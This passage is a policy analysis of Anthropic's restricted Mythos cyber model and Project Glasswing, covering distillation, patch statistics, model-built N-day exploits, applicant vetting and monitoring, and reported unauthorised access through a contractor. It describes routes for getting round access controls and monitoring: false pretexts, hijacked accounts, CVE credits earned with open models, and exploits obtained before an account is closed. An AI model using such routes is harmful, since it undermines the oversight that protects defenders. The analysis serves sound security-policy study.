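If a thief took Mythos's parameters, the head start would end that day, because the thief would have the whole model. Partners never receive the parameters, so the thief would have to get them from Anthropic or from a cloud company that runs the model. Someone who stole a partner's account would get much less, because Anthropic can monitor the account and close it.

Copying a model through its outputs is slower. In *distillation*, a developer asks a model many questions and trains another model to imitate its answers. The new model can acquire some of the original's skill without its safeguards. Anthropic says people do this to Claude on an industrial scale, according to Help Net Security.

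Restricting Mythos makes distillation harder, since few accounts can ask it for exploits. But Fable uses the same underlying model and answers ordinary programming questions. Since the model's security skill depends on its general ability with software, someone training a copy on Fable's harmless answers might reproduce part of that skill. Anthropic says the techniques it uses in Fable 5.2 reduced the data that copiers collected by 90–99%, but this is the company's own measurement.

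Nobody has shown how much distillation helped Z.ai. Researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal copy of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to the outlet, and the claim is unproven. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that distillation helps open models keep pace on benchmarks, though not necessarily by much. Z.ai's practice training for GLM-5.3 supports this view, because a laboratory that can train the skill directly has less need to copy it. Better protection against distillation would probably have lengthened the head start somewhat but not prevented it from ending.

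### Anthropic's forecast and what happened

Anthropic made its first forecast on 22 May, when Cheng and colleagues wrote that models at Mythos's level would become widely available in 6 to 12 months. On 2 June, Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have such models 6 to 12 months from then, which means 2 December at the earliest. It warned that these companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

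Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about three months before that date. If Anthropic's test of the model is right, the forecast put the event that matters most to defenders too late. The forecast was more accurate about the number of companies. By the start of December, OpenAI clearly had a comparable model, Z.ai had one at least for exploits, and DeepSeek was not far behind on networks. Other companies made claims with less evidence. For example, SC Magazine UK reports that 360 Security Technology, in China, announced a system that its founder called "China's version of Mythos". It is debatable whether all these companies amount to "many".

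The original Glasswing partners therefore had a head start of just under five months in exploit-writing. The roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic added in June had less than three months. Security teams that had to wait for Anthropic to open its verification programme in October had no head start, because attackers had by then been able to download GLM-5.3 for more than a month. Those teams could also use GLM-5.3 or apply to OpenAI.

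Vetted defenders also get a new head start when a developer restricts a better model to them, because they can use it to look for flaws that attackers' models may not find for some months. Help Net Security quotes a Mozilla engineer who said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in scans for vulnerabilities.

The value of those months depends on how fast AI improves. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened this to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 went well beyond even that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At the eight-month rate, a five-month lead makes the defenders' model about one and a half times as capable as the attackers'. At the 4.7-month rate, the same lead makes it about twice as capable, so when progress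 speeds up, a shorter lead can still give defenders the same advantage in capability.

### Whether a short lead is worth having

One argument against restriction is that a short lead makes it pointless. Everyone outside the programme loses a useful tool immediately, and attackers get an equivalent before the partners have repaired much.

Some critics doubt that there was any lead. SANS, a security training organisation, says other teams had already built systems with the same capability around ordinary models. It cites researchers who found ten unknown flaws in Chrome using a mid-tier open-weight model and purpose-built software. In another replication, Vidoc Security combined GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 with a free coding agent, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. These cases make it plausible that expert attackers would have gained little from a wider release. They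 are weaker evidence about criminals who can't build such software, whom a ready-made model helps most.

The argument also depends on how the length of the lead compares with the time a repair takes. Z.ai's partners had about two weeks. The Shrinkpic volunteers needed three weeks just to write and release one patch, so a two-week head start would have ended before they finished. Five months would have been enough for them and for most of the websites that use their program, but not for replacing the old equipment in a power grid.

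The usual reply is that a short lead makes early access more urgent, because defenders need to start sooner. OpenAI argued in August that defenders had less and less time to act and should get the strongest models before attackers used AI at scale. AISI likewise describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare.

This reply depends on whether defenders can use their access to repair flaws in the time they have. There is some evidence that access at least helped them find more flaws. The Mediafax post also describes a paper that compared 13 large US firms in Glasswing with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not join. By that comparison, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 120% more flaws after they got the model. The gain was only about 40% when they were compared with 26 large firms outside China. Anthropic also chose the 13 firms, so they may have been improving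 anyway.

Urgency is a reason to give defenders the model early, if they can use the time, but it isn't by itself a reason to keep everyone else out. A short lead makes a narrow programme harder to justify, because each week of vetting uses up a larger share of it. The organisations that joined in June had already missed eight of roughly twenty weeks. To justify exclusion, a developer also has to show that a general release would have given attackers the capability much sooner than they would otherwise have got it. Anthropic could probably have shown this for exploit-writing in April, when the difference was about five months.

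It would be hard to show the same for that level of skill now, because anyone can download GLM-5.3, including defenders. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's models to win a three-month hacking contest against live networks, though experts he spoke to expect more attacks before defences catch up. Keeping Mythos 5.2 restricted can therefore be justified only by what it can do that the open models can't.

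## Whether flaws are fixed during the head start

Anthropic's first partners had just under five months before attackers could download a model about as good at writing exploits as Mythos Preview. That head start protects people only if someone fixes software flaws before it ends. The public figures show far more flaws found than fixed, but they leave out most of the partners' own fixes, which could easily outnumber those counted.

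### From a candidate to an installed patch

If Mythos Preview had found the missing check in Shrinkpic, its finding would have started as a *candidate*, a possible flaw that no person had yet reviewed.

In the next stage, *triage*, Anthropic sends the candidate to one of six security firms, where someone reproduces the problem, decides whether the flaw is real and how serious it is, and writes a report for the two volunteers. Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits the whole process. By 2 November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates on Anthropic's dashboard, about 17%.

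A confirmed flaw may then wait again before it reaches maintainers. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by this route. Some of the others were duplicates, but Anthropic admits that many were real flaws it had lacked the capacity to report.

Anthropic had sent another 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. Maintainers hear about flaws sooner this way, but they have to filter out the false alarms themselves.

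Maintainers then have to write, test and release a patch. In May, Anthropic said that a high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks on average to patch. The true average is probably longer, because that figure covers only flaws that have been patched. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws reported to them.

Finally, several thousand website owners have to install the new version. For larger projects, other organizations often have to repackage the patch before users can install it. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a flaw in Linux's networking code that let a stranger take over some servers without logging in. An Anthropic researcher reported it, and the fix changed four lines. The kernel's developers released the fix in mid-October, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, which package Linux for millions of users, were still preparing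 their own versions. A security researcher found about 2.1 million servers with the relevant feature exposed to the internet, and he had already seen someone scanning for what looked like this flaw.

Old software also delays fixes. IBM and Red Hat found and fixed more than 400 unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries, according to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026). Many companies run old versions of such libraries and can't upgrade without risking a breakdown, so IBM and Red Hat adapt each fix to the old version. Companies outside their programme have to wait for the public release.

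A company that finds a flaw in its own product doesn't have to report it to someone else and wait for a reply. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic doesn't give their severity, but it attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code.

### The figures of 22 May

Anthropic published its first detailed figures 45 days after it launched Project Glasswing. They cover two separate searches.

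The partners searched mainly their own software and found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic gave no total for the flaws that partners had fixed, but its examples included Mozilla's 271 Firefox fixes and a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of patches.

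Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 candidate flaws, of which Mythos Preview rated 6,202 as high or critical severity. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 were real flaws and agreed that 1,094 were high or critical. If reviewers confirm the rest at the same rate, the search had already found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

By then Anthropic had privately reported 1,596 findings of all severities to the maintainers of 281 projects, and it knew of 97 patches. Most of these reports (1,129) concerned findings that no reviewer had checked.

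Some news outlets mixed up the two searches. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026) attributed the 10,000 flaws to the open-source projects, but the partners had found them. It also gave the number of validated flaws as 1,726, while Anthropic's update gives 1,587. The higher figure probably comes from the dashboard, which counted findings of every severity, while the update counted only those the model had rated high or critical. The two figures seem to describe different samples because the update gives a confirmation rate of 90.6%, while VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives 90.8% for the dashboard in May. Of the candidates the model had rated high or critical, 1,587 were confirmed as real, and 1,094 of those were also confirmed as serious.

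Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: maintainers were still early in the 90 days its policy allowed them, some patches were released without announcement and were hard to count, and Mythos Preview was adding work to an already overloaded system. If the first reason was right, many more patches would follow soon.

### The figures since May

| Anthropic's open-source search | 22 May | 2 November |
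|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Findings reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patches Anthropic knew of | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reported findings | 6% | 12% |

More patches followed, and the patched share doubled, but it is still low, partly because many of the reports were recent. By November, though, every report that Anthropic had sent by 22 May was well past its 90 days. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 findings reported by 22 May, about three in five of those findings would still have had no patch. Some were false alarms or duplicates that needed none, so the record is somewhat better than that figure suggests, but still worse than Anthropic led people to expect in May.

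VulnCheck's figures look much worse because they count only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, the list of hashes beneath the dashboard's totals. Its researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 fixes in November, 15 more than two months earlier, and called the result a staggering failure. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeated the figure. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared the sources and found that Anthropic's total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. In September, the dashboard gave 421 patches and the ledger 202, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). By the dashboard's count, maintainers released about 208 patches in the two months for which VulnCheck counts 15.

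The larger figure is better for measuring repairs, but Anthropic's glossary doesn't explain why the ledger is so far behind. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has an interest in casting doubt on other people's data. Anthropic also has an interest in a high total.

Both counts leave out most of what the partners did. Cornelißen notes that when Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly fixes it, nothing appears on the dashboard. CNA reports that partners and Anthropic found more than 33,000 flaws rated high or critical, but doesn't say how many were fixed. In April, Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned and on the vulnerabilities fixed, as far as it could disclose them. It partly did so in its May update, but seems not to have published a separate report by the 6 July deadline.

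This also affects Schneier's complaint that almost none of the flaws had patches. He was right about the open-source search in June, but outsiders can't tell whether he was right about the partners.

### Why some maintainers asked for fewer reports

By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, saying they were severely short of time and needed longer to design patches. They were also dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports from other people, and a volunteer can't tell a good report from a bad one without reading it.

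If the Shrinkpic volunteers have ten hours a week between them and each report takes five, they can handle two reports a week. A third report doesn't lead to another patch and may delay one, because the volunteers have to decide which report to read first. If all three describe real flaws, the volunteers also hold a growing list of ways to break into their users' websites, which somebody could steal.

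Anthropic's unchecked reports made this worse for some projects. In the autumn Anthropic discovered that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates of each other, so it lowered three of its published totals. Each duplicate had taken someone a little time to handle. VulnCheck reports that curl's maintainers assessed 25 of 34 published findings from Anthropic's open-source scanner. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated the other six low severity. Cornelißen warns that this count rests on a LinkedIn post he couldn't see. Since 26 October curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, because its maintainers could no longer handle the "avalanche" from all sources in private.

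The request for fewer reports is reasonable, but the volunteers can't fix a flaw that Anthropic holds back, and a rival's model may find it. When a project can't keep up, the best answer is to send the worst flaws first, each with a tested patch. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* partly follows this approach. The company commits to agreeing on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports, and to including a suggested patch where it can.

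The same policy shortens the deadlines. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish details after 30 days if the flaw is of high or critical severity and after 45 days otherwise, or sooner if a patch comes out. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days. Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers are about to find the same flaws, since secrecy then protects users for less time. But many maintainers failed to patch within 90 days, so unless they get help, Anthropic will probably publish more flaws before a fix exists under the new policy.

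Money for that help came late. On 21 August, about ten days before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Anthropic announced the Defender Advantage Fund. It offers $35 million in Claude credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers, for three kinds of work:

- patching existing flaws in widely used projects
- automating the scanning and patching process in ways that other projects can copy
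- trying more ambitious designs that protect a project against a whole class of attack.

Anthropic planned to begin with a few large pilot grants. The fund addresses the right bottleneck, because a model can draft patches, run tests and sort duplicates in addition to searching for flaws. But a volunteer can't use credits to cover a month off work, and somebody who understands Shrinkpic still has to decide whether a patch breaks anything. Anthropic's $4 million donation in April was in cash, but it was much smaller than the fund. Almost none of the fund's work can have been finished during the original partners' head start.

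### How a patch helps attackers

An attacker who knows which lines the volunteers changed to fix a flaw doesn't have to search the rest of the code. Working out the flaw from those lines, called *patch diffing*, used to take skilled people days or weeks, which gave users time to update. The WannaCry worm of 2017 began spreading 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it.

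In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (2026), Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much of that time is left. They gave six models 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. For each patch, a model received the changed lines, the severity rating, and copies of the program from before and after the fix, but no internet access. The model first had to write a file that crashed only the old copy, then turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret file normally out of reach.

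Mythos Preview produced crashes for 14 of the 18 flaws and exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Opus 4.8, the best of the public models, built two exploits with its safeguards off. Mozilla's fixes were typically visible in its public code for 19 days before they reached users in a Firefox release, so an attacker with Mythos Preview could have built exploits long before anyone was able to install the patch.

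Windows was a harder test because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. Xiao and colleagues chose 21 patched flaws in the Windows kernel and asked the models to go from an ordinary account to full control of the machine. Mythos Preview succeeded with eight, at an average cost of about $2,000 each, and no other model succeeded with any. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14 and took full control with at least one. Even with Microsoft's automatic update service, which is fast by industry standards, a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of a company's machines.

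A real attack requires more than the study tested. The Firefox test used only the browser's code engine, without the barriers that surround it in the full program, and the Windows exploits need an account on the machine. An attacker also has to choose targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Still, the models had only what any attacker can get once a fix is public, so the study is good evidence that updating slowly is now much more dangerous.

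For the partners, the date of a patch therefore matters as well as the number of patches. If the Shrinkpic volunteers release theirs in June, most website owners have two months to install it before thieves can get a model like GLM-5.3, whereas a release on 30 August leaves almost no owners enough time.

The restriction also protects people with no connection to Glasswing. Every month, software companies patch flaws that their own staff found. While attackers lack a model that can turn those patches into exploits within hours, users who update a week late usually come to no harm.

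### When a fix takes a flaw away from an attacker

A patch stops an attack only if an attacker already knew about the flaw or would have found it. If a thief has been using Shrinkpic's flaw for a year, the patch stops him on every site that installs it. If he would have found the flaw in October, a patch in June prevents the October attack. But if he would never have looked at Shrinkpic, the patch prevents nothing, and owners who don't install it are worse off because the patch reveals the flaw.

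Well before AI models could search for flaws, researchers tried to measure how often two parties find the same one. In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart studied a private collection of exploits and concluded that outsiders seldom discovered the same flaws within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris studied public bug records for software such as browsers and found considerably more overlap. Both results can be right, because people who collect exploits prefer flaws that are hard to find, whereas many people search a popular browser's code with similar tools. A fix to Chrome is therefore more likely to deprive an attacker of a usable flaw than a fix to an obscure program, though each fix to the obscure program matters more to its few users if someone does attack it.

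There is little evidence so far, in these studies or elsewhere, on how often two AI models find the same flaw. Garrity found 18 published flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Someone may have discovered those flaws independently, or removed them by accident while changing the code.

The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two in September to 1,670 in November. Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so VulnCheck is wrong to read the increase as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. The increase does suggest that Claude models often found the same flaw more than once, and a rival's model might find it too. This is weak evidence, however, because one flaw can cause several different crashes in a single scan.

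The evidence is better on how many flaws remain. In mid-October OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel for ten days, at a cost of about $1.2 million. Hackaday reports that the model reproduced 1,700 bugs and built 948 working exploits, each of which gives an ordinary account full control of the machine. In the same ten days other contributors patched more than 100 kernel flaws of this kind. By then the Linux Foundation had been a Glasswing partner for six months. If so many exploitable flaws were left in some of the most closely studied code in the world, an attacker who loses a few hundred of them to patches can use others.

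That makes it important to start by patching the flaws that are easiest to find. Anthropic could estimate which these are by searching the same code several times and counting how often each flaw turns up.

### A simple model of costs and benefits

A rough calculation shows which of these quantities matters most. It compares the restriction with a general release in April, when attackers would have started on the same day as everyone else. The net benefit $B$, measured in successful attacks avoided, is

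$$B = A + P - E - L$$

- $A$ is the number of attacks avoided during the head start because attackers can't yet exploit ordinary patches in hours. An attack that merely moves from May to September doesn't count.
- $P$ is the number of later attacks prevented because maintainers patched flaws before attackers had a similar model.
- $E$ is the number of attacks that excluded defenders suffer and could have stopped with the model.
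- $L$ is the expected cost of a leak, which is the chance of one multiplied by the extra attacks it would cause.

The patches enter through

$$P = n \times i \times q \times a$$

where $n$ is the number of flaws patched, $i$ is the share of vulnerable systems updated before the head start ends, $q$ is the chance that attackers would have found a given flaw, and $a$ is the number of attacks they would then have carried out with it.

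Only $n$ has a public figure. In May it was 97 patches in 45 days, which gives about 390 over six months. This estimate assumes that the pace stays constant, that the head start lasts six months, and that every patch came from the restricted model's findings. All three assumptions are doubtful. Anthropic began its search in February, so the 97 patches took longer than 45 days, and counting from then gives only about 160 to 215 in six months. Some of the findings also came from Claude models that the public could already use.

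The partners' head start ended at the end of August, when attackers could download GLM-5.3. The best figure for that period is therefore the 421 patches on the dashboard in early September. The newest figure, 629 patches in the 209 days to 2 November, is equivalent to about 550 over six months, but it includes patches from after the head start ended.

The other numbers below are invented to illustrate the calculation. Suppose that $A$ is 100 and $E$ is 120, and that there is a 5% chance of a leak that would cause 1,000 extra attacks, so $L$ is 50. Suppose also that half of all vulnerable systems update in time, and that attackers would have found one flaw in ten and used each one they found for ten attacks.

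| Case | Patches | Later attacks prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| May's pace over six months | 390 | 195 | 125 |
| November's pace over six months | 550 | 275 | 205 |
| The head start as it happened | 420 | 210 | 140 |
| November's pace, but one system in five updates in time | 550 | 110 | 40 |
| November's pace, but attackers would have found one flaw in fifty | 550 | 55 | −15 |

The restriction does more good than harm in the first three rows, with either May's or November's figures. Installation and rediscovery affect the result more than the choice of month. If attackers would have found only one flaw in fifty, the restriction does slightly more harm than good, even at the faster pace of patching.

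Such a low rate is possible. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 published CVEs and knows of attacks on only two of them. One is a critical flaw in the publishing software Ghost that let a stranger read a site's database. But attacks can go undetected, and early patches may be the reason there were so few. The figure also measures how often attackers used these flaws after Anthropic reported them, while the model depends on how often they would have used them without those reports.

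At November's pace and with the other assumptions unchanged, the restriction also stops being worthwhile if the chance of a leak exceeds about one in four. The harm to excluded defenders, $E$, is harder to estimate. Claude Security's 2,100 patches with Opus 4.7 suggest that many of these defenders could do useful work without Mythos, which lowers $E$. But small projects with nobody to run such a tool gained nothing from either model.

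The partners' own fixes could outweigh all of this. The partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws by July, and fixing 2% of them would mean about 2,600 patches, four times the open-source total. A company can also push an update to its own customers much faster than a volunteer can persuade strangers to install one. So the strongest evidence for Glasswing may be figures that Anthropic and its partners haven't published on how many of those flaws they have fixed and how many customers had the fixes by the end of August.

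## Whether vetting keeps the capability with defenders

An attacker could get access to Mythos without stealing its parameters by applying under a false pretext, taking over an approved user's account, or getting a job at an approved company. Anthropic and OpenAI vet applicants, but they expect the vetting to miss someone, so they also monitor the people they admit. In *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for companies, OpenAI concedes that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

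### Applying to Anthropic

Suppose the researcher who found Shrinkpic's flaw wants Mythos 5.2. She signs in to Anthropic's verification portal and applies as an individual, which limits her to Defense Access, the broadest of the three tiers in the Cyber Verification Program. She needs a paid plan and a physical photo ID, and must describe her security work.

A company gives its legal name, address and registration number, and must attest to certain security measures. For Defense Access, these are multi-factor login and replacing its API keys (the secret codes that let programs use the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December, Anthropic will require a login method that resists phishing and will stop accepting long-lived keys. The higher tiers also require background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic.

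For Red Team Access, a company must show that it carries out authorised attacks as part of its work. An in-house red team, which attacks its own employer's systems to test them, must show that the employer takes security seriously, for example with a recognised certificate or a bug bounty that has run for a year. The team must also supply professional certifications, published research or a redacted report of an earlier test.

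A testing firm can qualify with one item from a short list that includes a professional accreditation, authority to issue CVE numbers, and a recent CVE that credits the firm with finding the flaw. The CVE credit looks like the weakest of these because it is evidence of skill, which a dangerous applicant also has. A criminal group could now use GLM-5.3 to find a flaw, report it and collect the credit. The group would still need a registered business and somebody willing to show ID, and Anthropic doesn't promise to approve everyone who has a credit.

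To get Specialized Access, organisations must show that they have permission to test critical systems and explain which of their tasks Red Team Access doesn't allow. When Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into this tier in October, it said they didn't need fresh approval for current models. Anthropic tells most operators of critical infrastructure that Defense Access is enough, so an early Glasswing member may have more permissive access than an equally careful company that applies today.

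Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access. An honest water company in a country where this could happen can't remove the risk by sending better evidence.

### Applying to OpenAI

OpenAI's trusted-access programme, now part of Daybreak, requires individuals to provide government ID, have a paid plan and prove that they are at least 18. Since 1 October they have also needed a hardware security key, a small physical device used to log in. OpenAI says a passkey stored on a phone doesn't count. The key makes it harder to take over an approved account remotely.

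OpenAI no longer accepts individuals for Daybreak Red, though some have access as an exception. An independent researcher can therefore apply only for the broadest tier in either company's programme.

To get Red, a company must pass Persona's business check and OpenAI's review, and use single sign-on, which lets it control its employees' logins in one place. Under OpenAI's August contract terms, the company promises that its application is accurate and agrees to report any changes. It must give access only to staff who need it and tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects somebody else is using its credentials. If its use breaks the terms and injures a third party, the company must cover OpenAI's resulting costs without the usual limit on liability. That clause will do little to deter a shell company with no assets, though a large bank will take it seriously.

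| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber (Daybreak) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals for Defense Access, organisations for all three tiers | Individuals for Blue, organisations for Blue and Red |
| Proof of identity | Photo ID and perhaps a live selfie; organisations add registration details | Photo ID for individuals, a business check for organisations |
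| Proof of purpose | A description of the work; higher tiers add certificates, accreditations or past reports | A description of the work; Red and GPT-6 Cyber each need separate approval |
| What the broadest tier unlocks | Malware analysis, incident response and confirming flaws, with Mythos included | Similar work on GPT-6 Sol and some other models, but normally not on Astra |
| What higher tiers unlock | Exploit development and authorised attacks; Specialized Access adds critical systems | Exploit development and authorised attacks, with specialised cyber models |
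| What stays forbidden | Mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference | Unauthorised access, theft of data or passwords, denial-of-service attacks, help for sanctioned groups |
| What the developer keeps | Requests and answers, usually for 30 days; some organisations are exempt | Data under the customer's ordinary terms; zero retention needs a separate arrangement |
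| How access ends | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it if it sees a violation | OpenAI can suspend it without a refund; individuals also lose it if they switch off required security settings |

### Permission to attack

The most important rule in both programmes is that users may attack only systems they own or have permission to test. A model can't reliably check this, so both companies rely on what customers tell them. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves every test beforehand, but it doesn't ask to see each approval.

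OpenAI relies more heavily on such promises as its models refuse less. In May it listed credential theft among the activities its safeguards would still block for approved defenders. In August it published an example in which a user asks for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password protection and decrypts the browser's stored cookies, which can give someone access to another person's accounts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused under Blue, and GPT-5.6-Cyber complied under Red. Authorised testers need such tools because real attackers use them, but once the model will build one, OpenAI relies mostly on the customer to use it honestly.

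An approved company could also give unvetted people access to the model. Both developers therefore let companies with ordinary access use the model only for their own internal work. A company that wants to use Mythos for its clients needs a second approval from Anthropic. If it runs a service, its own staff must operate the model and review the results, and clients can't send instructions to the model. OpenAI says that approved partners in its partner programme also keep control of the model.

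### Monitoring after admission

Anthropic vets an applicant once but can monitor every later request. By default, automated systems flag suspicious activity and a person reviews the flags. Anthropic's safeguards also analyze several requests together, because misuse may only show up as a pattern. For example, asking about one company's login page is ordinary, but asking the same question about 400 unrelated companies would be suspicious.

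The records are themselves sensitive, because a hospital's conversations with Mythos may amount to a list of its unpatched flaws. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warns companies that safety monitoring and possible government visibility are now closely connected. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic will use the retained business data to manage malicious activity and won't train new models on it. This addresses the common worry about training, but not the risk of theft or government access.

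Some organisations are exempt from retention and can use the verification programme for internal work without Anthropic storing their requests. Anthropic can still block an exempt customer's request as it arrives, but it can't search the past month's requests for a pattern.

Anthropic is testing a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as combining zero data retention with automated monitoring. The records stay in storage the customer controls, where automated programs check them. Help Net Security reports that Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe are among the companies trying it. The compromise makes sense for well-known companies with secrets to protect. With an unknown firm, Anthropic would want to be sure the firm couldn't alter the records.

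OpenAI has added monitoring for GPT-6 Cyber. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

Monitoring can stop a long campaign, but it often comes too late to stop a single theft. Mythos Preview has turned a public patch into an exploit in under an hour, so a thief could get an exploit before Anthropic closes his account, and he would still have it afterward.

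### Admitting a thief or refusing a defender

A vetting scheme can fail by admitting someone who misuses the model or by refusing a legitimate defender. Stricter checks usually reduce the first error and increase the second.

Suppose 1,000 people apply and 20 of them are criminals. One check stops 90% of the criminals and wrongly refuses 5% of the defenders, so it admits 2 criminals and turns away 49 defenders. A stricter check stops 95% of the criminals but refuses 15% of the defenders, so it admits 1 criminal and turns away 147 defenders. Keeping out that one extra criminal means refusing 98 more defenders. This may be justified for a model that can take over a power grid, but it would not be for one that explains how malware works.

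The number of misusers also grows with the programme. If a share $r$ of approved organisations misuse the model and there are $n$ of them, the expected number of misusers is $n \times r$. If the organisations behave independently, the chance that there is at least one is $1 - (1 - r)^n$. With an invented rate of one in 1,000, this gives:

| Approved organisations | Expected misusers | Chance of at least one |
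|---|---|---|
| 50, as in Glasswing's first months | 0.05 | 5% |
| 200, as after the June expansion | 0.2 | 18% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 99% |

The operator of a programme with fifty members can reasonably hope that none of them misuse the model, but has to assume that some do once there are thousands. OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, so it already has to assume some misuse.

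Counting organisations also understates the risk, because each has many employees. Red Team Access allows up to 75 people per organisation. If 200 organisations filled all their places, 15,000 people could use the model. Even if only one in 10,000 misused it, Anthropic should expect one or two misusers. Anthropic does enforce the limit, and a company that exceeds it loses access in every workspace until it removes the extra people.

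Assuming a fixed error rate probably understates the errors in larger programmes. Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners itself, and companies such as Cisco and Apple were unlikely to want the model for crime. When anyone can apply, some people will apply in order to misuse the model, so the error rate may rise as membership grows.

Tiers reduce the harm that each misuser can do. In Anthropic's hacking test, Opus 5.5 succeeded 4 times under Defense Access, the broad tier, and 34 times under Red Team Access, the higher one. If harm were proportional to these successes, which is a crude assumption, eight or nine misusers with Defense Access would do about as much harm as one with Red Team Access. Anthropic can therefore use a much quicker check for Defense Access.

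Wrongly refused defenders are harder to count than misusers, because a developer may never learn of the mistake. On OpenAI's community forum, a user reports in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* that they passed the identity check but were still refused, and that support staff couldn't explain or escalate the refusal. The user says Anthropic approved them instantly. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a user in Saudi Arabia describes about ten failed attempts with an ID card and a passport. These anecdotes don't show how common the problem is, and forum readers can't tell whether an applicant is honest.

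OpenAI has admitted to at least one technical fault in its verification process. It removed access from the affected individual accounts and told their owners how to apply again. It apologised but didn't promise to restore their access. Its support staff can't overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. Keeping the checks secret makes them harder for a thief to prepare for, but it leaves honest applicants guessing why they were rejected.

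A delayed review has a similar effect to a refusal until it is finished. Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access are currently taking longer than the two-week target because demand is high. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier get it while they wait, which is a sensible way to limit the harm from the delay.

### The unapproved users of Mythos Preview

The first known failure at Anthropic came from outside the application process. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly. They had gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing.

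One member of the group was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, and the group used that person's access. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they also used information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI training startup. Fortune explains that this information about Anthropic's past practices helped them guess where to find the model. Bloomberg's source said the group could also access other unreleased Anthropic models.

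The group reportedly used Mythos Preview for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, and avoided cybersecurity work. On 23 April, Fortune reported that the group still had access.

Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The company said it had found no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor's environment or affected Anthropic's own systems.

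These reports all rely on Bloomberg's, so they don't confirm one another. But Bloomberg had seen documents, and SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, so the group very likely gained access. The claim that the group did nothing dangerous is weaker, because it comes from an anonymous source who feared reprisals and had good reason to make the episode sound innocent.

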